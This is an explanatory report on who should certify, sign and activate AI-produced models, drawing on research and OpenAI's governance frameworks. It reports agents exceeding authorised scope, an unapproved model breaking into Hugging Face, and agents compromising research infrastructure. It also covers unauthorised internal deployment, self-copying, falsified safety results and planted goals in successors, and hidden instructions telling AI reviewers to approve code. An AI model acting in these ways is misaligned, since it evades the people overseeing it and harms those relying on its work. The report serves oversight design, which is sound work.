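# Who may sign and activate models that AI systems produce

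## What are model signing and activation, and where do AI systems come in?

A trained machine learning model is a set of files containing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, and the settings a computer needs to run it. Signing a model means attaching a cryptographic signature that ties the holder of a secret key to that exact set of files. Activating a model means putting it to use serving real users, informing real decisions or doing internal work for its owner.

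Until recently, people did nearly all the work that comes before signing and activation. AI systems now do much of it. They write training code, run experiments and produce candidate models, which are models proposed for use but not yet approved. Some organisations allow all of this but let only named people certify a model as fit for its purpose, sign it and activate it.

### From experiment to rollback

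A lender might, for example, use a credit model to estimate how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a loan. The model begins as an experiment. A data scientist might suspect that the regularity of someone's income predicts repayment better than its size, then explore the data and write scripts to test the idea. This step produces code, notes and many failed attempts. In training, the scientist or an engineer runs the code on a chosen dataset to produce the first actual model. The same team, sometimes with separate testers, then evaluates the model on data it was not trained on and writes up the results. An engineer then enters the model in a model registry, the database that records each version, its origin, its test results and its approval status.

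Microsoft's *AI Model Promotion with dstoolkit-mlops-v2* (2025) describes how one team arranged these early steps for a customer. The data scientists had their own code repository, with only light automatic checks, so that they could experiment quickly. When a model met the agreed requirements, people copied its source code and tests by hand into a second, stricter repository and registered the accompanying dataset. An automated pipeline there retrained the model on the full dataset and entered the result in the registry as a production candidate. The registered model was therefore a new one, which software had built from code and data that people chose and moved. This was ordinary practice, with no AI agent involved.

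After registration, the lender has a candidate and a file of evidence. For certification, an approver examines the evidence and records that the model meets stated requirements for a stated use. The approver is a named person, other than the candidate's author, with authority to accept or refuse it. This has usually been the job of a validation or risk team in a bank, and of a product owner or senior engineer in a software company. Whoever controls the key, often a release engineer, then signs the model. Operations staff activate it as a running service by changing a setting so that live applications, perhaps only a small share of them at first, use the new model.

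From then on, the operations staff and the model's owner monitor error rates, complaints, and signs that current applicants no longer resemble those in the training data. If these measurements turn bad, an engineer rolls the service back to the previous version and records an incident. Rolling back activates an older model, so an organisation has to decide in advance whether the on-call engineer needs fresh approval to do it.

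### Certifying, signing and activating

These three acts differ in kind, but people easily speak of them as one. They can happen within a minute of each other, sometimes with a single button marked "approve".

Certifying a model is a judgement, and even a competent approver can get it wrong. It covers only the use the approver considered, so a model certified for credit cards is not certified for mortgages. Signing is a cryptographic act, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed these files and that nobody has altered them since, but it is not evidence of the model's quality. Activating is an operational act, and it is the only one of the three that directly affects a loan applicant.

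Certifying, signing and activating a model can each happen without the others. A lender may certify a model but never activate it because a better one arrives the following week. An approver may withdraw a certification after the economy turns and the model's estimates drift, yet the old signature will still pass its check because the files haven't changed. A model can also go live without being certified or signed. Microsoft's team considered letting data scientists experiment directly in the production repository. One drawback it listed was that the pipeline would train, publish and deploy experimental models not intended for production, unless engineers added filters to prevent this. This could happen without anyone deciding to skip approval, because the pipeline treats every change as a release.

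### How much of the early chain AI systems carry

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on the early steps. The figures cover coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps with limited supervision. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's developer prices.

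Running time is a crude measure, because an agent that spends four hours on a dead end still adds four hours to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly says that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents but is little evidence of how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, which suggests that a person was still guiding the agents much of the time on work of about a day's length, even when it succeeded. The classifier set aside tasks whose outcome it could not determine, so these results cover only the clearer cases.

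OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure dominated the output in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. Of the stages in the credit model's path, agents have taken on the most work in experiment and training. They do little of the choosing, and OpenAI states that people still decide whether to deploy.

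Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the share of its research work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, at which the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks under close direction, and none was at AL5.

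According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5, the top level, would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Because the definition includes deployment, an organisation that reserves activation for people will stay below AL5 on that work by choice, however capable its systems become.

Both companies' figures are self-reported, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation level. The 26% figure may still be right, but the rise from under 1% depends partly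 on where a Claude grader draws the line between "collaborates" and "leads".

Outsiders have little to compare these numbers with. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, likewise found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research AI performs. They say that AI already automates significant parts of the work, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

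The one substantial outside assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its results on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR found that people were still in control and that AI helped mainly as a research assistant. This evidence is about speed, so it supports the general picture but does not confirm the 26%. It is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish,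 an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this difficulty in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but defended the redactions, saying the details would help others go faster.

As agents produce more, people have more to read. The Russian-language article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) summarises an internal Anthropic study of October 2026. The study estimated that in some teams, reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week. Staff said that checking results and coordinating the work seriously limited wider use of agents. Anthropic already uses software for most checks on its agents' conduct. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents are at work at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform, a monitoring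 system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 reach a person.

### Separation of duties

Banks have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. One employee enters the recipient, account and amount of a payment. The payment is held until a second employee compares it with the invoice or the customer's instruction and either releases it or sends it back. The payment system enforces this split by blocking any release from the login that made the entry, whatever that employee's rank.

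The general name for this is separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single person or system can both produce something and approve it. The second employee can catch the first one's mistakes, and anyone who wants to steal needs an accomplice. It doesn't protect against two people who collude, and it does little if the second employee clicks "release" without looking.

For models, the author corresponds to the employee who enters the payment, and the approver to the employee who releases it. "Author" has to include both the AI agent and the person who set it to work. Otherwise an analyst could have an agent train a model and then approve it themselves, as though they had no part in making it.

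The parallel is weaker for the check itself. An employee who releases a payment can compare the amount with an invoice. The approver of a credit model has no such document and has to judge, from tests on past borrowers, how the model will treat future applicants. This can take hours, while checking a payment takes a minute.

### An invented lender

In this invented example, a consumer lender has an AI agent that trains 200 candidate credit models a week. An analyst in the lending team wrote the agent's instructions and started it, so the analyst and the agent together count as the author. The agent tests all 200 candidates, ranks them by its own test results and submits the top five, each with a report. Two approvers who had no part in setting up the agent have ten hours a week between them to review what it submits.

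Ten hours of reviewing time allows two hours for each of five models. If the lender requires both approvers to examine every model, each approver has one hour per model. If they reviewed all 200, they would have only three minutes per model, which is too little for a proper review.

In practice, the agent rejects 195 candidates a week that no person has seen. The approvers can still turn down all five that reach them, but ten hours a week is not enough to find out whether the sixth-ranked candidate was better, or whether the agent ranked the 200 by a measure the lender would have chosen. The lender can double the number of candidates by renting more computers, but to double the review hours it has to find more time from people who know enough about credit models to reject one.

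## Why keep approval out of the hands of the system that made the model?

The lender in the invented example could clear its backlog at once by letting the agent approve its own best model, since the agent has already run the tests and can work all night. The five main arguments against this start from different premises, and most of them show only that the approver should be separate from the agent, not that it must be a person.

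### Makers repeat their own errors

An agent that misreads the lender's definition of "behind on a loan" will probably train a model on the wrong definition and then write tests that use it too, so the model will pass. The argument for separate approval assumes that a maker's mistakes carry over into its checks, and that the lender can find a checker who makes different mistakes.

There is good evidence that mistakes in code carry over into later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the agent's earlier work. They ran hidden tests after every request but didn't tell the agents the results. On average, the final code passed all the hidden tests in only 51% of chains. The agents tended to submit work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance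 of a mistake.

Models can also judge their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models rate code patches, which are proposed changes to a program. When a user presented the patch in a new conversation, a working patch scored higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. That figure fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the project. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, found that models favoured their own answers over other models' answers, and more strongly when those answers were wrong.

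The bias may be smaller than such results suggest. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes some of the self-preference in earlier tests to evaluators' uncertainty about the right answer, which affects their judgments regardless of who wrote the answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no self-preference when models revised text to follow instructions whose results could be checked.

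The weak point of this argument is that the remedy need not be human. Khullar and colleagues note that the failures they found are fairly easy to avoid if developers move the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. A review by another AI model may also help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), 71.6% of the programs that OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 drafted passed their tests. The model's review of its own drafts raised this to 84.5%, and a review by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 raised it to 89.7%. When Claude wrote the drafts, a review didn't help.

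### High scores can mislead

Developers train and select AI agents by their measured results. If a score captures only part of what the developer wants, and the agent controls how the score is produced, training will favour whatever raises the score, including tricks that do not improve the model.

This can happen without any deception. Suppose each of the lender's 200 candidates would classify 80% of applicants correctly. If the agent tests each on a separate sample of 1,600 past borrowers, chance alone will spread the scores around 80% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest score will be about 82.7% on average. Even if the agent reports that score accurately, the model will still classify only about 80% of new applicants correctly.

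The problem also applies to AI systems that improve themselves. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a September 2026 preprint on such systems by scientists in China, and notes that researchers would need a reliable way to tell real gains in ability from the exploitation of weaknesses. Peter Bentley of University College London, who calls the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense", says such a system would have to test itself exhaustively in real-world settings.

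However, a data scientist whose bonus depends on the new model has the same incentive to choose a flattering test, so this is an argument against letting any author approve their own work. It also does little to justify a human approver who only reads the agent's report, because that person sees the same 82.7%. Test data that the agent has never had access to would expose the problem better than a human approver's signature.

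### Courts cannot punish software

An AI system owns no property and holds no licence, so fines, bans and lawsuits cannot deter it, and it cannot compensate a wrongly rejected applicant. If the threat of sanctions makes people more careful, and if people harmed by a model deserve redress, someone who can be sanctioned and can pay compensation has to be responsible for the model.

An article in the National Law Review on AI systems that build their successors makes this case by analogy with financial regulation. US broker-dealers must supervise the automated systems they use and name the individuals responsible for doing so, and a firm cannot escape liability for a malfunctioning trading algorithm by blaming the software. The article suggests that firms could likewise make a senior person answerable for each highly autonomous AI system, and require documented human approval before a model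 modifies itself or builds its successor.

Of the five arguments, this one most directly supports requiring a person, but it doesn't establish that the person must approve every model. The lender is liable for its lending whether or not an employee clicked "approve". A senior manager could answer for the whole process, including a rule that releases some models automatically. The named approver may also be blamed for a decision they had no real power over. The article partly addresses this risk by saying that the responsible person needs the authority to pause or restrict the system and enough understanding to know when to do so.

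### A locked door limits the damage

Security engineers limit what each account can do because an attacker might take it over. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, which might also have acquired goals its developer didn't intend. If the agent cannot activate the models it produces, a bad model can sit in the registry without harming a borrower.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, explain why this matters especially inside AI laboratories, where research agents have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence how future AI systems develop. Agents have also already overstepped. The US policy organisation IFP notes that in 2026, AI agents at more than one leading developer exceeded the scope that people had authorised for them.

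But reserving activation for people does little good if an agent has enough computing power, and enough freedom to use it, to run the model somewhere else. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent could use computers meant for experiments to run models for its own purposes without asking anyone to activate them, which the paper calls unauthorised internal deployment. An agent might also copy itself to outside machines.

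### Flaws can pass from one model to the next

When an AI system builds its own next version, a mistake it makes can persist after it has been replaced. Clymer and colleagues describe how an agent that writes training data could put dangerous knowledge or goals into its successor, and how an agent that runs safety experiments could falsify the results or add bugs to the code. They add that where developers use AI models to judge other models, the judges could fail to report harmful behaviour. The *National Law Review* article cites a laboratory's warning that misalignment, meaning a mismatch between a system's goals and its developer's intentions, could compound with each generation and become harder to understand.

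This assumes that flaws carry over from one generation to the next and that a person reviewing each generation has some chance of catching them. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment offers a parallel in code. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when the code they built on contained no earlier failures, but on only 61.1% when it contained three or more. Part of the general decline came from requests after a mistake tending to be harder. But when an agent repaired its mistake, the next request failed no more often than it would have on correct code, which is a good reason to check each stage before building on it.

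Whether a human approver would find a flaw in a model is much less certain. Suppose an approver has a 30% chance of spotting a hidden flaw at each generation. Over five generations, independent examinations would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of finding it. But if every approver relies on the same tests, later examinations will miss whatever the first one missed, and the chance stays at 30%. Evidence for the danger is also limited. IFP thinks the situation might get worse if a model with harmful tendencies took full charge of developing its successors, but concedes that such risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

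### From the 2024 red line to "bare minimum" safeguards

In March 2024, scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) turned this last worry into a rule. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself, or create new AI systems of similar or greater ability, without people's explicit approval and help. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories. Under the statement, developers bear the burden of showing convincingly, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not break this rule.

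The red line would not cover the lender's agent, because a credit model is far less capable than the agent that trained it. It clearly covers a research agent that builds its own successor. It requires both human approval and human assistance, and the assistance requirement is getting harder to meet as companies automate more of the work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), companies including xAI have set out visions of increasingly automated development that people would still supervise. If people assist less, human control has to depend more on their approval.

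The World Economic Forum (2025) took up the idea of red lines the following year, with unauthorised self-replication among its examples. Clymer and colleagues then tried to work out what would make automated AI research safe enough, drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They made four recommendations to companies at the frontier of AI development:

1. Understand the safety-critical details of how their AI systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, even as agents take over the work.
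2. Detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from capabilities developed through AI-accelerated research.
4. Secure critical AI software against theft by outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves.

The recommendations on understanding and misuse should be in place before agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The recommendations on disclosure and security should be in place before agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. The group was highly uncertain whether AI would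 ever improve that fast, and it described both thresholds as non-binding aids to communication.

Clymer and colleagues cite the 2024 red line as a starting point but admit that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". None of their four recommendations specifies who should approve a new model, what that person should examine or what should lead to a refusal. The recommendation on understanding comes closest to giving a criterion, since nobody can meaningfully approve a training process they don't understand. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

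### Evidence at the point of action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, points out that institutions don't usually govern doctors by monitoring their thoughts. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, and a different authority vouches for each. He proposes the same arrangement for high-risk actions by AI agents.

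The agent plans its work freely but cannot carry out the action itself. It declares what it intends to do, and a central service issues a unique identifier for that request. The agent then collects signed statements from independent sources, each confirming one condition and carrying the identifier. The central service checks the signatures, rejects anything out of date and applies a fixed rule to the facts, refusing the request unless every condition holds. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example of releasing software, the tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved, no review comments may remain open, and a scan must have found no serious security flaws.

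For a credit model, the lender could require test results from a service that the agent cannot alter and an approver's signed decision, both for the exact version being activated. The agent could gather this evidence but not forge it, because it wouldn't hold the signing keys.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a source can sign a false statement, that the fixed rule may be a bad one, and that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. Facts can also change between the check and the action, though short expiry times help. Gathering the evidence takes time and engineering effort, which he considers proportionate for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones. So far he has offered worked examples and a proof of concept, so it is not yet known how well the method would prevent bad releases in a real organisation.

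### The case against human gates

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, takes the opposing view for software in *The End of Code Review* (2026), arguing that AI agents should replace people as the routine reviewers of code. His paper draws on existing studies and has no new data.

His most practical objection is speed. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. As agents write more code, the queue for review grows. Delay can also do harm, since a lender that waits a week to activate a fairer model keeps using a less fair one for that week. IFP also warns that slowing AI development could delay economic growth and new cures.

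Requiring approval does have these drawbacks, but their size depends on which step needs it. The lender's agent can train and test 200 candidates a week without waiting for anyone, because only models going into service need approval. Monperrus would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs and regulated software for which a named person must be legally accountable. Credit models would often fall into that group. His case for automatic approval is much stronger for routine changes with little at stake.

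A harder objection is that approvers may understand less than the system does. Monperrus argues that people reading AI-written code are poorly placed to find subtle errors. There is also some evidence that AI reviewers can find errors that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 code changes with known bugs. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code went into the main project, and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards.

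Those reviewers got credit if the bug appeared among their top five comments. An approver also has to decide whether to accept the work, and Cuadron and Gupta found that models did much worse at this. Ten models that judged finished code were right only 53% of the time. The lenient ones accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones.

Monperrus suggests using several independent AI reviewers and requiring them to agree. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Those ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones under the usual formula, n / (1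 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would equal fewer than five independent ones. Monperrus acknowledges that reviewers may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and that an attacker could hide instructions in the code telling a reviewer to approve it.

An approver also doesn't need to understand a model better than its maker does. Cuadron and Gupta point out that someone who runs a program can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. In their experiment, a bare message that verification had failed, followed by one attempt at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. This works less well for credit models, because a borrower may take years to default and the approver can't find out sooner by trying the model. An approver who lacks both the expertise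 to question the evidence and a way to observe the outcome should refuse the model or call in someone who can judge it.

Monperrus's most serious charge is that a person's signature can hide the absence of control. He argues that reviews of AI-written code turn into rubber stamps because the code looks right, the tests pass and a proper examination takes too much effort. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao of Tufts University similarly warns that engineers can become rubber stamps when they cannot check agents' work in time. Such a signature can be worse than none, because colleagues, customers and regulators who see it may relax their own checks.

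This is a good reason to abolish empty approvals, but it doesn't show that the agent should approve its own work. An organisation can give approvers enough time and authority to refuse a model, or it can release the model automatically and openly record that nobody reviewed it. If the lender's approvers had to clear all 200 candidates at three minutes each, a record of automatic release would at least reflect the amount of checking more accurately than a record of approval.

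## Who reserves the decision to people, and what do their rules say?

The lender in the invented example could reserve approval to people in three ways. It could announce that people decide which credit models go live, but the agent could still activate one, which would make the announcement false. It could write a procedure that requires the head of model risk to approve each model. If the agent then activated one without approval, an auditor could find that the approval was missing, and the head of model risk would have to explain it. Or the lender could set up its systems so that the agent has no technical means of activating a model, and any attempt would fail.

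OpenAI has published something of each kind, though it gives far more detail about which office approves a model than about what its agents are technically unable to do. The bare statement came in September 2026, when OpenAI wrote that people at the company "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". OpenAI was describing its current practice, and it neither named an office nor promised to keep the practice. The statement still has some value, because the company would have misled the public if an agent turned out to have deployed a model by itself. OpenAI also admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It wrote that the decision to proceed must depend partly on its ability to preserve human control.

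### The chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets detailed rules for models that could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

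Before OpenAI deploys a model that the policy covers, automated tests estimate how close it is to these thresholds, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

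For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report. The report describes how the model could cause severe harm, which protections apply in each case, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's CEO, or "a person designated by them", makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the CEO's decisions where necessary.

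This rule names one office as the approver and a body that can overrule it. It also requires any designee to be a "person," which rules out handing the decision to an AI system. However, the approver has little independence from the company that built the model, because the CEO runs that company and stands to gain from the model's release. The company's leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, and decides whether to renew the members' one-year terms. A member who expects to recommend against a release therefore has reason to consider whether leadership will reappoint them.

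In a text for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described a stronger check, a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that approved either company's decisions to deploy models above a certain capability. The decision-making rules in the 2025 framework do not mention this board.

If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its own approval requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

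OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the policy. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it considers them necessary.

### Models that never reach the chief executive

OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones that only staff use, and to smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities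 have grown significantly.

Under this exception, an agent that produced hundreds of fine-tuned variants a week for internal experiments would rarely produce one that needed the CEO's decision. That is sensible for small variants, but the framework doesn't specify who approves them, or whether a person has to. The framework also depends on someone noticing when a variant is much more capable than the model it came from.

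OpenAI includes AI research by AI systems among the dangers it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. Signs of it would include an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or progress from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

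The High threshold specifically requires stronger security. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Neither threshold changes who approves a model. A research agent could therefore take over most of the work on its successor while the CEO still made the formal decision, relying increasingly on evidence the agent had helped produce.

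### What OpenAI's technical controls cover

The security requirements at the High threshold include some of what a technical bar would need. OpenAI says access should follow separation of duties and least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its work requires. A formal process must ensure that staff authorise, document, test and approve changes to systems before putting them into use. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure.

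It is unclear whether activating a new model counts as such a change. If it does, one employee with an agent could not activate the model alone. If it doesn't, the general process still calls for approval, but perhaps from only one person. The framework also lists limits on agents' credentials and mandatory human approval of their actions as possible safeguards against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. OpenAI describes these as examples, not a definitive list of what it will use.

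OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The controls it describes on access to the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models include approval by more than one party. This protects the files against theft and tampering, but someone allowed to open them might not be allowed to approve the model. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the rules on deployment decisions. OpenAI called that earlier framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published the newer document.

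Neither framework mentions signing keys or specifies whether OpenAI signs its models, who would hold the keys, or whether its systems block unsigned models from running. The access rules make it less likely that an agent could activate a model by itself, but they don't establish that it couldn't.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model that nobody had approved for release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This gave OpenAI reason to impose firmer technical limits. A rule that reserves only activation to people would not have prevented the attack, because the model could already do harm during testing.

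On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which models ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, fell sharply. On 7 August the company added restrictions for Astra, a model it was developing. Over the following week, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

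These figures are good evidence that the technical restrictions changed what researchers did. But such restrictions can be narrow. OpenAI limited work on only one class of models, and its researchers appear to have moved most of the freed computing power to others. If the lender barred its agent from activating credit models, it would also need to check whether the agent could still activate the models that set credit limits.

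OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a rule for stopping work. When monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring software uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

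This rule is stricter in one respect than the rule for releases, because doubt leads to a pause and the teams on duty can act without waiting for the CEO. But OpenAI expects its staff to carry out the pause, whereas a technical bar would stop the activity automatically when the 30 minutes ran out.

### How the rules changed after Astra

When OpenAI published the current framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical threshold and expected to update the document before it had one. But on 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and 11 days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation and set out stronger safeguards for the model.

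Whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development is debatable. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August, but others had continued or resumed in more secure environments. If the new security requirements counted as the safeguards the framework called for, OpenAI could let this work go ahead. On a stricter reading, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had published what a Critical model requires. The framework doesn't settle which reading is correct, and OpenAI applied it itself.

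OpenAI has since proposed making the decision earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalize the practice.

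This proposal addresses the weakness that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because it would require a decision while a model is still in training, when the model may already have tools and access to computers. One training run may need several such decisions. The published guidelines would need to specify who can refuse to let a run continue. Otherwise, the documentation could become a formality that researchers complete before moving to the next stage.

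In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model advances to each stage, from research to internal use and then external release. The determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board committee. The 2025 framework instead requires the group to review the reports for every deployment in scope. The newer November wording may only reflect the larger number of decisions now made before release, but read literally, it allows some of them to go ahead without the group.

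### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has refused at least one major release. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI also discusses holding back the model.

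The case is evidence that OpenAI's process can lead to a refusal even when the company has planned a release and has commercial reasons to go ahead. The reason for the refusal is also relevant because a model that exceeds its authorised scope during a test might also exceed its permissions as a research agent, including any limit on approving its own work.

The refusal is weaker evidence about who held the power to refuse. Under the 2025 framework, the CEO or a designee made the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. If the group recommended the refusal, that would suggest its advice carries weight. We could infer much less about the group if the CEO acted against its advice or because of public pressure after the summer's incidents. The refusal also concerned a public release, and a company can withhold a model from customers while its own staff continue to use it.

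An outsider also cannot judge how demanding the process is from one refusal. They would need to know how many models came up for approval and how many of those had comparable problems. The lender's approvers could publicly refuse one alarming model and approve the other four that week with little scrutiny.

### Outside checks on OpenAI's process

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will have access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can also talk to the people responsible for the work.

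These assessments could improve the evidence an approver sees. Apollo plans to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

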